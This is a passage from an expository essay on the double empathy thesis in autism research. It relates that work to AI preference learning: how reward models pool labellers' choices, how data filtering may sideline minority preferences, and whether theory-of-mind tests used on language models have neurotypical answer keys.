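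The students' impressions of how much each man revealed about himself are better evidence of a mismatch. They thought non-autistic men revealed clearly less to autistic partners than to non-autistic ones. Autistic men seemed to reveal slightly more to autistic partners, which matches what the men themselves had reported, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The students were poor judges of how much the men in the conversations liked each other. On a four-point scale, they rated autistic men's likeability 0.57 points lower than the men's own conversation partners had. For non-autistic men the gap was 0.31 points. Jones and colleagues suggest that meeting an autistic person may create a better impression than watching one, but their study did not test this. In preference learning, labellers who judge recorded behaviour are also watching from outside, and the people in the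 recording may have felt quite differently.

Observers may err partly because they look for the wrong signs. *The social self* describes a study that found less mutual gaze and fewer backchannels in autistic and mixed pairs than in non-autistic pairs, with no difference between autistic and mixed pairs. An observer who judges rapport by these signals will rate it low in both autistic and mixed pairs. Yet de Marchena and colleagues report that autistic pairs who used fewer of these signals had better rapport, so the observer would also rank the autistic pairs in the wrong order.

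### Whether the thesis is too vague to test

Lucy Livingston and colleagues have argued that the double empathy thesis is not specific enough to test properly. According to the cross-cultural study, critics say that the thesis makes vague predictions that are hard to prove wrong, and that few researchers have tested it systematically.

Milton's thesis can fail a test only if researchers measure people's dispositions in advance. *The social self* quotes a passage in which he and colleagues describe a breakdown in understanding "that can happen between any two people" and is more likely when their dispositions differ greatly. Without prior measurements, a defender can say that an autistic and a non-autistic person who get on well had similar dispositions, and that two autistic people who misunderstand each other had different ones. Both explanations may be true, since autistic people vary so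 much.

In the 2020 Telephone study, for example, the researchers took the mixed chains' poor results as support for the thesis. When the mixed chains did as well as the others in 2025, the researchers suggested that age, gender, ethnicity or masking might have hidden the effect. Future studies can test this by matching people on age, gender and ethnicity and measuring masking with a questionnaire. If the effect still doesn't appear, supporters of the thesis should count that against it.

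One way to answer the critics is to specify the mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people. Davis and Crompton (2021), in *What Do New Findings About Social Interaction in Autistic Adults Mean*, call it a "multifaceted misattunement", which could cover almost anything. An explanation based on how similarly people move is much more specific. It predicts who will misread which film, and that prediction can be wrong, as it was in Japan.

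Another reply, *All the workplace is a stage* (2026), extends the thesis to explain why autistic people do not always find each other easier to interact with. It accepts the criticism that the evidence has not shown that interactions go more smoothly between people of the same neurotype. It argues that neurotypical expectations still apply when no neurotypical person is present. Two neurodivergent colleagues may judge their conversation by those standards and work hard to meet them, which makes it tiring and awkward.

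This explanation is plausible, especially in an office, but it makes the thesis harder to refute, because the thesis can now explain both good and bad conversations between autistic people. Researchers could test it, for example, by telling half of a group of autistic pairs that nobody will mind if they avoid eye contact or skip small talk. If neurotypical expectations are the problem, those pairs should get on better than the rest.

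*The social self* proposes a rival explanation called "double invisibility". On this account, non-autistic people constantly produce nonverbal signals and expect them from others, while autistic people produce and expect far fewer. Neither group notices its own habits, so each misjudges what the other is doing. Unlike Milton, its authors keep the idea that autistic people have a basic difficulty with automatic nonverbal communication. They also think double empathy predicts that autistic people will synchronize their movements better with autistic partners than with non-autistic ones, and they cite a study that found no such advantage.

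If hidden expectations are the problem, revealing them should help. Rum and colleagues' disclosure result fits this explanation, but it fits double empathy equally well. A match effect would help distinguish mismatch from signals that are hard for everyone to read. The three largest studies with autistic and non-autistic people on both sides (the cross-cultural study, *Nuances of Double Empathy* and the registered report) did not find a clear match effect.

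### Machines that read the same cues

Some preference-learning systems already use people's reactions as evidence. Yuchen Cui and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people's faces as they watched a computer-controlled agent perform a task imperfectly. They trained a neural network to estimate from these reactions how well the agent was doing. The network could then use live reactions to improve the agent's behaviour, and could also judge a robot's movements in a different task. The researchers mention gestures as another possible source of feedback but tested only faces.

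This method learns what an expression means from examples, so a designer doesn't have to decide that a smile signals approval. This helps if the examples include people who react in different ways. If nearly all the examples come from non-autistic people, the network may be less accurate about autistic users' faces, much as Cheang and colleagues' viewers judged autistic narrators' happiness less accurately. If autistic people's reactions also vary more from person to person, adding some autistic faces to the training data would solve only part of the problem.

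In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Akanksha Saran and colleagues used records of where people looked while playing Atari games to improve several methods of learning from demonstrations, including one that infers a reward function. Looking at part of a screen is a different cue from looking at someone's face, so the findings about eye contact in conversation don't tell us whether this method would work worse for autistic players.

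Response times provide a third cue. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, and Shen Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this to estimate preferences from fewer choices. Their method relies on a model in which a person gathers evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold. Let v be the strength of her preference and a her threshold, which measures how cautious she is. In the simplest version of the model,

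v / a = average choice / average decision time,

where a choice counts as +1 if she picks the option she prefers and −1 if she picks the other.

Suppose two people have equally strong preferences (v = 1), but one has a threshold of 1 and the other a threshold of 1.5. The first picks her preferred option 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. The second, who is more careful, picks hers 95 per cent of the time but takes 1.36 units. A system that assumes a threshold of 1 for both will correctly infer a preference strength of 1 for the first person but will infer only 0.67 for the second, even though she chooses more consistently.

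This error might affect autistic adults. In Farmer and colleagues' study of decoys, autistic adults chose more consistently and more slowly than other adults. A higher threshold would produce both differences, though slower reading could also explain the extra time. If each person's threshold stays the same from choice to choice, the error, like a wrong β, would matter mainly when a system weighs one person's preferences against another's.

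None of these three studies compared autistic and non-autistic people, but researchers have tested machines that read autistic people's emotions, usually for use in therapy. In *Personalized machine learning for robot perception of affect and engagement in autism therapy*, Ognjen Rudovic and colleagues (2018) used video, sound and bodily signals from 35 autistic children in two cultures to estimate their emotions and engagement. Models adapted to individual children were more accurate than a single model used for everyone.

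Their system estimated the children's emotions and engagement, not what they wanted. The researchers also measured its accuracy by how well it agreed with human experts who had rated the children's behaviour. If the experts misread a child, a system that agreed with them would repeat the mistake and still score well. By contrast, Cheang and colleagues, and Rum and colleagues, compared observers' ratings with what the autistic person reported feeling.

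## How labellers' judgements become one reward model

Labellers who compare a chatbot's answers say which one they prefer, so nobody has to guess it from their faces or movements. Their preferences can still get lost when developers combine thousands of people's choices into one reward model. Developers also decide whom to recruit, how to instruct them and whose answers to discard. They have sensible reasons for these decisions, but any such decision could reduce the influence of people who judge answers differently from the majority.

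### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a labeller will choose A:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β fixed at 1, so a labeller will choose A 88 per cent of the time if A scores 2 points higher than B.

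Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to reduce a penalty called the loss. For each comparison,

loss = −ln P(the chosen answer beats the rejected one).

When A's score is 2 points higher than B's, the loss is 0.13 if the labeller chose A and 2.13 if she chose B, so a choice the model failed to predict changes the scores much more than one it predicted. If many labellers judge the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted share of choices for A equals the actual share. In practice only a few people judge each pair, and the model has to generalise from similar pairs.

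The formula contains a score for each answer but nothing about the labeller, so it applies the same scores to every labeller. Suppose 48 per cent of labellers choose a blunt answer over a softened one. The model will learn the same small gap between the two scores whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two groups disagree strongly. Developers can tell these cases apart only if they know who made each choice and have several choices from each person.

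A labeller's choice between two answers reveals little about the reason for it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that labellers may give different weight to accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone. Because paired choices hide many of these differences, the paper recommends also collecting other kinds of feedback, such as ratings on a scale.

### When a slight preference outvotes a strong one

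Suppose 85 per cent of labellers choose the softened answer 60 per cent of the time, and the other 15 per cent choose the blunt answer 95 per cent of the time. Across all labellers,

share choosing the blunt answer = 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48.

The reward model therefore scores the softened answer 0.07 higher. This small gap pushes the chatbot towards softened answers for everyone, including people who strongly dislike them.

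We get the opposite result by averaging how strongly people prefer each answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithm of a person's odds of choosing the blunt answer measures how much more she values it. This is −0.405 for the larger group and 2.944 for the smaller one, so

average strength = 0.85 × (−0.405) + 0.15 × 2.944 ≈ +0.10.

The two results differ because labellers can do no more than choose the same answer every time, however strong their preference. Even if the smaller group always chose the blunt answer, that answer's pooled share would rise only to 49 per cent, which would not change the outcome.

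Using the average as the standard assumes that log-odds measure strength of preference in the same units for everyone, which requires everyone to have the same β. If the smaller group has β = 1.5 while the rest have β = 1, its members' preference is only 2.944 / 1.5 = 1.96 units strong, and the average becomes −0.05, which favours the softened answer. If autistic adults choose more consistently between chatbot answers, as Farmer and colleagues found they do between products, a near-unanimous preference among autistic labellers may partly reflect consistency rather than strength of preference.

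Using the average also assumes that one person's strong preference should outweigh several people's weak ones. That is a moral judgement, and someone who believes in one vote per person could reject it. If each person gets one vote, the softened answer wins easily.

The figures in this example are invented. The smaller group could be autistic people, lawyers or anyone else who likes directness, and only a survey could show who is in it.

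### A correction for mixed populations

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse this problem and propose a partial remedy. They take the average strength of preference as the goal, citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In their example, 70 per cent of people slightly prefer one option and 30 per cent prefer the other. Standard training picks the first option however much the 30 per cent dislike it, so the total harm has no limit.

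They also calculate how much weight each person gets. When the differences between answers follow a bell curve, standard training produces a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of her choices, p(1 − p), where p is her probability of choosing a given answer. The variance is 0.24 for someone who chooses one answer 60 per cent of the time and 0.0475 for someone who chooses it 95 per cent. If those figures were typical of their choices, the less certain person would get about five times as much weight.

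The most confident people keep some influence in the limit, although Aouad and colleagues conclude that they are ignored. Their weight falls towards zero, but it multiplies a preference that grows just as fast, so their influence levels off, as it does for the people who always choose the blunt answer.

Standard training fits the reward model to the share of people who chose each answer. The sign estimator changes the loss so that the model only has to give the higher score to the answer that more people chose. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of the average preferences if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. Developers can use the sign estimator without knowing which labeller made which choice.

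The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each a language model given a summary of a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated people gave preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Standard training disagreed with the population's true average on about 12 per cent of pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on 8 per cent. The sign estimator did better even though the simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so it has some tolerance for violations of that assumption.

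But the sign estimator would not help the people who prefer blunt answers. The softened answer has 52 per cent of the pooled choices, so it would also get the higher score from this method. Preferences here are far from symmetric, because many people lean slightly one way and a few lean strongly the other. A neurodivergent minority with strong, distinctive preferences would create the same pattern. The method should do better when tastes are spread evenly around the average, as they may be in most cases.

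No method can recover the average preference in every population from choices like these, as Aouad and colleagues acknowledge. Developers could keep track of each labeller and fit separate models to groups or individuals, but that requires more data from each person.

### Whose opinions reward models match

Researchers can also examine a finished reward model to see whose opinions it favours. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven openly available models, mostly in 2024. Each model scored every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages, compared them with the percentages of people who gave each answer, and rated the match from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

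In Elle's tests, the match between models and people depended more on the model than on the group of people. On a second dataset, PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models tended to rank groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the American surveys. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

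Shared training habits could explain this agreement, but so could the method. A model that gives every answer nearly the same score produces nearly equal percentages, so it will match any group whose members are evenly split, even if it has learned nothing about that group's opinions. If some groups are more divided than others, several such models would rank the groups similarly.

Elle also tried three ways of telling the models which group to represent. This had little effect, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the instruction. Developers therefore can't assume that adding "the user is autistic" to a reward model's input would make its scores reflect autistic people's preferences.

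None of these comparisons included a neurodivergent group. The closest result comes from a test of stereotypes, in which a model chooses between answers that rely on a stereotype, contradict it or say that the facts are unclear. All the reward models did worse on questions about disabled groups than on questions about some other groups, such as women. The disability questions include some about autistic people, but Elle reports the result only for disabled groups in general. The test also measures what a model assumes about people, not whether it shares their preferences.

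*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful analogy from dialect, though it is not evidence about neurotype. The study tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. It used a computer program to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from mainstream English. After translation, the models identified the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically reliable for 12 of the 17 models.

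In one example, the prompt was a request for the PIN to a partner's phone. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that revealed the PIN when the exchange was in mainstream English, but did the reverse when it was in African American Language.

It is less clear whether the models penalise the dialect itself. All 17 scored mainstream English higher than the machine translations. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no reliable difference. The machine translations may have scored lower because they sounded odd. In earlier research, speakers of the dialect rated text from part of the translation process only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The test with human texts was also limited, because they came without the prompts that reward models normally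 need.

A similar test for neurotype would be harder to build. African American Language has documented grammatical rules, and its speakers can check a translation. Autistic writing has no comparable grammar, so a program that rewrote text to sound autistic might mostly add stereotypes. Researchers would do better to collect messages that autistic and non-autistic people wrote for the same purpose and check whether reward models were equally good at picking the answers each group preferred.

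### Choosing labellers who agree

Developers influence the pooled choices before training begins by deciding who gets to label. OpenAI, for example, selected labellers for InstructGPT, a 2022 model that came before ChatGPT, partly by how well their judgements agreed with those of its own researchers.

This is a reasonable way to find people who understand the instructions, but agreement also depends on taste. Suppose half the questions in a screening test are about accuracy and half about tone, and the researchers always prefer the softer tone. Two applicants agree with them on 90 per cent of the accuracy questions. On tone, one agrees 60 per cent of the time and the other, who likes bluntness, 5 per cent. Their overall scores are 75 and 47.5 per cent, so a pass mark of 70 per cent would reject the second applicant, although both are equally good at spotting errors.

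It is hard to know how common such screening is now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents for six families of language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Developers said little about how they selected and trained labellers or how labellers' backgrounds might affect the data. Recent documents also left out much about how developers collected human feedback.

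NVIDIA has been more open about its practice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 labellers. Labellers needed relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and each gave a short reason.

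Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most and averaged them. If those three differed by more than 2 points, the researchers dropped the comparison, because the question might be too subjective or some labellers might have missed something important.

Suppose four labellers find a softened answer slightly better, rating the comparison −1 each, and a fifth finds the blunt answer much better, rating it 3. The average of all five is −0.2, which rounds to 0, and Wang and colleagues don't train reward models on ties. But their filter discards the fifth rating, so the average becomes −1 and the comparison counts in favour of the softened answer.

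If 15 per cent of labellers like blunt answers, 97 per cent of random panels of five include at most two of them. Whenever the other members of such a panel give similar ratings, the filter removes the minority's ratings.

Wang and colleagues let labellers reject both answers, the option whose absence worried Mockaitytė. But they removed the whole comparison if even one labeller rejected both, so the reward model could not learn from that rejection or the reasons for it.

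This filtering is reasonable. If four programmers notice that some code will crash and the fifth misses it, including the fifth rating in the average makes the data worse. Reward models trained on the dataset scored 82.4 per cent on one standard test and 73.7 per cent on another, about 10 percentage points better than earlier models. The filtering may explain part of the improvement, but the dataset also had more specialists and more varied questions than earlier datasets.

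Agreement among the remaining labellers reached 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to removing outliers and disputed comparisons, which makes it weaker evidence of quality. Developers could limit the risk by filtering heavily on questions with a correct answer and lightly on questions of tone. The labellers' written reasons would help developers distinguish the two. "The code crashes" points to an error that others can check, while "I had to search for the main point" describes a preference.

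### Removing inconsistent labellers

Some labellers are inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a labeller who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that developers should check whether a labeller's response reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others.

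They distinguish several reasons why a labeller may be inconsistent. She may have no opinion and answer because the task requires it, as people often do in surveys. She may form an opinion on the spot, which then depends on what she happens to notice. One labeller rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. She may also have misread the task, or have a real view that is still unsettled.

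Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person had rated identical material at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no opinion and 14 reflected an opinion formed on the spot. All 44 cases were inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how often labellers in general lack an opinion.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot would be. The researchers found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other version.

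In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of labellers rated requests as less harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. Removing inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. Labellers who answered purely at random would instead make the pooled preference look weaker without favouring either side.

Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so she will look consistent whether or not she has thought carefully. Filtering out inconsistent labellers would then favour people who give extreme ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues describe whether such filtering improves reward models as an open question.

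They also tested whether labellers' demographic, political and psychological traits predicted inconsistency, and found no moderate or large effects. This finding covers only the traits they measured, which don't appear to include neurotype. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) lists the dataset's psychological measures as moral and personal values, empathy, openness and familiarity with AI.

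Experiments on choice suggest that a consistency filter could affect neurodivergent labellers in different ways. It might remove more people with ADHD, since several studies found that their choices follow value less closely. Autistic labellers might pass more often, given their consistency when choosing between products. But the University of Tokyo study found that wording strongly influenced autistic adults' decisions about risk, so they might do worse on a test that changes only the wording.

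Developers could estimate a noisy labeller's β, a measure of the noise in her judgements, and allow for it instead of removing her. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models could do this, but object that a single measure of noise can't distinguish a person with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording.

Consistency checks can also miss differences in how labellers interpret the question, a problem that matters more for neurotype. One labeller may think a "helpful" answer is an informative one while another thinks it is a comforting one, and both may answer consistently. If autistic and non-autistic labellers tend to understand "helpful" differently, a developer could mistake a disagreement about the word for a disagreement about what people want from a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend statistical tests that compare how different groups interpret a question, along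 with interviews in which labellers explain their answers.

### Training people to answer as the algorithm assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to express their preferences in the way a preference model assumes, without changing the preferences themselves. Designers usually try to improve the model of how people express preferences instead.

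Participants in one study compared short clips of a van crossing a grid. The van lost a point for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose the van collects two coins in one clip while driving away from the destination, and in the other it drives straight towards the destination. Someone who counts the points so far will prefer the first clip, while someone who judges the van's decisions will prefer the second. If an algorithm assumes that people count points when they are really judging decisions, it will learn the wrong values for coins and destinations.

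The researchers tested three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. They displayed the relevant number beside each clip, taught people to calculate it, or changed the question. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" They also repeated the teaching experiment using a new game set in space for the comparisons. The table shows whether people's choices moved reliably towards the intended rule.

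| Change | People per group | Towards points so far | Towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the calculation | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it, then switching games | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Displaying the number is only a proof of concept, because it requires designers to know the reward function they are trying to learn. The other two methods are practical, and in most cases the algorithm learned a better reward function from the resulting choices. But when people learned to count points, the algorithm learned a worse reward function, even though their choices fitted its assumption more closely. Choices that fit the assumption don't help if they leave out information the algorithm needs.

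Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains the failure after the switch to the space game. Judging decisions takes more work than counting points, and participants also had to learn a second game. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people who had learned to judge decisions rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned to count points. The first group was also less confident that they could do the calculation.

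A score of 2.4 is still on the easy side, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The researchers point out that even untrained participants mostly judged the van's decisions, which left less room for training to increase that tendency.

If fatigue is the reason, this kind of training could work less well for people with ADHD, who tend to lose attention faster over a long task. The researchers did not test this, and their exclusion rules would have made it difficult. They removed anyone who scored too low on a comprehension test or who even once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not, so a single lapse of attention could disqualify someone who understood the game. These rules excluded 19 of 49 people from the teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the one that changed the question.

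Such checks are useful because a person who doesn't know that sheep are bad can't make meaningful comparisons. They also mean that the results describe people who learned the rules quickly and stayed attentive. In the teaching experiment, the researchers excluded one of 11 people who learned to judge decisions but nine of 19 in each of the other two groups, so the remaining participants may have differed in more than their training.

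Training can also make people give answers they disagree with. When asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, participants who learned to count points gave a rating of 4.2 out of 7, where 7 meant always, while those who learned to judge decisions gave 6.3. This does no harm in the game, because the researchers had told everyone what each object was worth and could check what the algorithm learned. Nobody can check what a chatbot labeller wants in the same way. If her training teaches her that polite answers are better, her choices will fit the reward model well whether or not she agrees.

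These experiments involved sequences of moves, and the rules they compared mostly coincide when a labeller judges a single chatbot answer. But the wording of the question matters for chatbots too. Asking "Which answer gives you more information?" and "Which answer is kinder?" separately would be clearer than asking which is more helpful. That could help any labeller, and it would let people say whether they want information or comfort.

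### Whether any dataset records neurotype

Developers could test many of these concerns directly if they knew which labellers were neurodivergent. As of December 2026, a search for public preference datasets finds none that records neurotype, although one may exist. PRISM records nine characteristics, including age, education, religion and fluency in English, but not neurotype or disability.

Recording labellers' traits can reveal real differences in their judgements. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset of harm ratings, found that people who had seen more abuse online rated requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education rated them as less harmful. Ratings also varied with combinations of traits.

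Adding a question about neurotype to PluriHarms would not have achieved much, because 2 to 4 per cent of adults have ADHD, so probably only two to four of the dataset's 100 raters do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a larger dataset, with 3,603 labellers in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. If ADHD is as common among them as among adults generally, between 70 and 145 of them have it. That would be enough to detect a moderate difference in how often a filter removes them or in which answers they prefer.

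Labellers may have good reasons not to answer a question about their neurotype. A diagnosis is private medical information, and labellers whose work depends on passing quality checks might fear losing that work if they disclose one. Some are neurodivergent but have no diagnosis. An independent research team could make the question optional and keep the answers from the company that assigns the work. Short questionnaires about autistic or ADHD traits would include people without a diagnosis, though they would measure traits rather than neurotype.

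## Tests of theory of mind and who sets the right answers

A chatbot could match labellers' average preferences perfectly and still misunderstand the person using it. Researchers often use theory-of-mind tests to measure how well language models infer what people think and feel. Psychologists developed many of these tests, and popularised others, while studying autism. The best models now answer most of the questions correctly. Whether this means the models can understand neurodivergent people depends on how the test designers chose the correct answers.

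### Where the tests came from

Psychologists first used false-belief tasks in the early 1980s to study young children. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave one to autistic children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the researcher asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. Four of the 20 autistic children passed, compared with 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. The researchers concluded that autistic children have a specific difficulty with other people's beliefs.

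A follow-up study, *The autistic child's theory of mind*, tested the minority of autistic children who could pass such a task. They had to work out what one person thinks another person believes, and they did much worse than the comparison groups. Psychologists later wrote "advanced" tests for autistic people who passed the simple ones. The table lists the original task and the best-known advanced tests.

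| Test | Introduced by | Task | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally–Anne | Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985 | Predict where Sally will look | The logic of the story |
| Strange Stories | Francesca Happé, 1994 | Explain why a character lied, joked or bluffed | Story logic and markers' judgement |
| Faux pas | Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 1999 | Spot a tactless remark and judge what the speaker knew | A social norm |
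| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 1997 | Choose a word for the look in someone's eyes | Agreement among raters |
| Animated triangles | Abell, Happé and Frith, 2000 | Describe what two moving triangles are doing | The designers' intention |

### When the answer depends on the author

Two people who understand a scene equally well may still answer a question about it differently, in which case the answer key depends on whose reading the test's author adopted. This is hardly a problem in the Sally-Anne test, since anyone who has followed the story and the question should say that Sally will look for her marble in the basket.

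Some Strange Stories also have logical answers. *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) used an Italian version in which Max is looking for his racket. His brother Simon, a notorious liar, tells him it is under the bed. Max knows Simon lies, so he will look in the cupboard instead. But each story also has a question about why someone acted or spoke as they did, and markers must decide which explanations to accept.

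The faux pas test relies more on convention. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. Test-takers must say whether anyone said something they should not have said, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. Nothing in the story establishes what Lisa knew, so the second answer follows only if we assume that a friend wouldn't insult curtains she knew to be new.

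Not everyone shares the norm behind such stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues wrote new stories for *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) and found that about 16 per cent of people's responses did not identify an offensive remark where the researchers had intended one. Some of those people may have missed the point, but others may have understood both characters and thought the remark acceptable.

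The Eyes test has no story that determines the right answer. In *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version*, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (2001) explain that two of the researchers picked a target word, which would count as correct, and three alternatives for each photograph, then showed them to eight judges. They kept the photograph if at least five judges chose the target and no more than two chose any one alternative. Otherwise they changed the words and tried again with new judges.

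They then tested 40 photographs on 225 adults they called "normal", almost half of them Cambridge students. They dropped four photographs because fewer than half the adults chose the target or more than a quarter chose the same alternative. For one of the remaining 36, only 52 per cent chose the target. The researchers relied on consensus because, they wrote, there is "no objective method" for identifying a mental state from an expression. According to *How to read 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes'* (2022), the photographs came from commercial magazines of the 1990s.

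If a woman in one photograph was bored but most of the 225 adults thought she looked thoughtful, someone who correctly saw boredom would lose the mark. A program that always chose the most popular word would score 36 out of 36, while members of the public in the study averaged 26 and the 15 autistic adults averaged 22. The program would only have learned how most people label the photographs, though it would appear to read minds far better than people do.

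The designers of the triangle films had a specific meaning in mind. *Windows to the Social Mind* (Chahboun, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes a film in which the large red triangle persuades the small blue one to leave. Viewers get full marks for appropriateness if they describe the persuasion, and fewer if they say the red triangle pushed the blue one out. A separate scale measures how far a description refers to mental states, from 0 for "floating" to 5 for "convincing".

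If Edey and colleagues are right about how people interpret movement, this answer key will tend to favour viewers who move like the non-autistic experimenters who made the films.

A neurotypical answer key therefore matters least for false-belief tasks and the more logical Strange Stories, but it could matter a good deal for the faux pas, Eyes and triangle tests.

### Whether the tests measure theory of mind in autistic people

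Even when the answer key is sound, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily reveal a poor theory of mind. A child may know what Sally believes but struggle with the wording of the question. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, point out that deaf children, blind children and children with language impairments are also more likely to fail false-belief tasks. In studies comparing autistic and non-autistic participants, vocabulary predicted the results better than autism did.

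Gernsbacher and Yergeau also argue that the most famous findings do not replicate. In the original studies, autistic people scored about 1.7 standard deviations lower than others on Strange Stories. In more than a dozen later studies, the average gap was 0.23. Gernsbacher and Yergeau treat this as compatible with no difference because their unusually wide 99.9 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. The usual 95 per cent interval, calculated from the same figures, runs from about 0.08 to 0.38, which suggests a small difference, far smaller than the original one.

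Their strongest evidence is that scores on different theory-of-mind tests barely correlate. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between Strange Stories and the Eyes test was only 0.09. If both tests measured the same ability well, people who did well on one should usually do well on the other.

The triangle films have similar problems. *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* (Andersen, Rimvall and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,546 Danish adolescents, 54 of them autistic. Scores only weakly distinguished the autistic adolescents from the rest. The paper also cites an analysis of data from 3,099 people that found small differences between autistic and non-autistic participants. Some of these appeared even in films where the triangles were not trying to influence each other's minds, so theory of mind can't fully explain the differences.

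Other researchers have found differences that language does not explain. Wilson and Bishop (2020), in *Judging meaning*, gave 71 autistic and 120 non-autistic adults tests that included implied meanings, awkward conversations and triangle films. The autistic adults scored lower overall even though they had better vocabularies. Those with lower scores had more difficulty communicating face to face, according to their own reports and researchers' ratings.

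This is good evidence that the tests can predict something about everyday life. But Wilson and Bishop expected a specific difficulty with theory of mind and instead found a more general difference in how people judged communication. The researchers' ratings also came from a standard autism assessment, in which a trained researcher talks to the person and rates their behaviour. Milton would object that this attributes to the person being assessed a difficulty that may belong to both people in the conversation.

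The Eyes test has attracted the most criticism. In The Transmitter's *It’s past time to stop using the Reading the Mind*, psychologists who had reviewed 1,461 studies write that 63 per cent gave none of six main kinds of evidence that the test measures what it should. One common kind of evidence was that autistic people score lower, which the psychologists call circular because researchers also use the low scores to argue that autistic people have a poor theory of mind.

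They also doubt that people agree about the photographs as much as the scores suggest. In a multiple-choice test, people choose the target word about 70 per cent of the time. When a 2019 study asked people to use their own words, fewer than 10 per cent of the answers were similar in meaning to the target. In another study, people who saw one of the photographs without any words rated its expression as positive. The test offers only "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified" for that photograph, so people who choose the target, "distrustful", may be picking the least bad option.

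In *Response format changes the reading the mind in the eyes test performance*, Lim, Brewer and colleagues (2023) used ten of the test's photographs to check whether multiple choice creates the gap in scores between autistic and non-autistic people. With multiple choice, autistic adults averaged 6.0 correct answers and non-autistic adults 8.5. When participants answered in their own words, the averages fell to 1.5 and 2.8. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age and verbal ability, so neither the format nor vocabulary fully explains it. Multiple-choice scores correlated fairly strongly (0.59) with scores on a test based on videos of social situations.

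However, Lim and colleagues marked the free answers by how close they came to the original target words, so their study supports the format but can't show whether the answer key is right. Knowing which other words autistic people choose would help. If they tend to agree on a different word, they may be reading the photograph differently from the majority, but if their choices are scattered, they may find the photograph hard to read.

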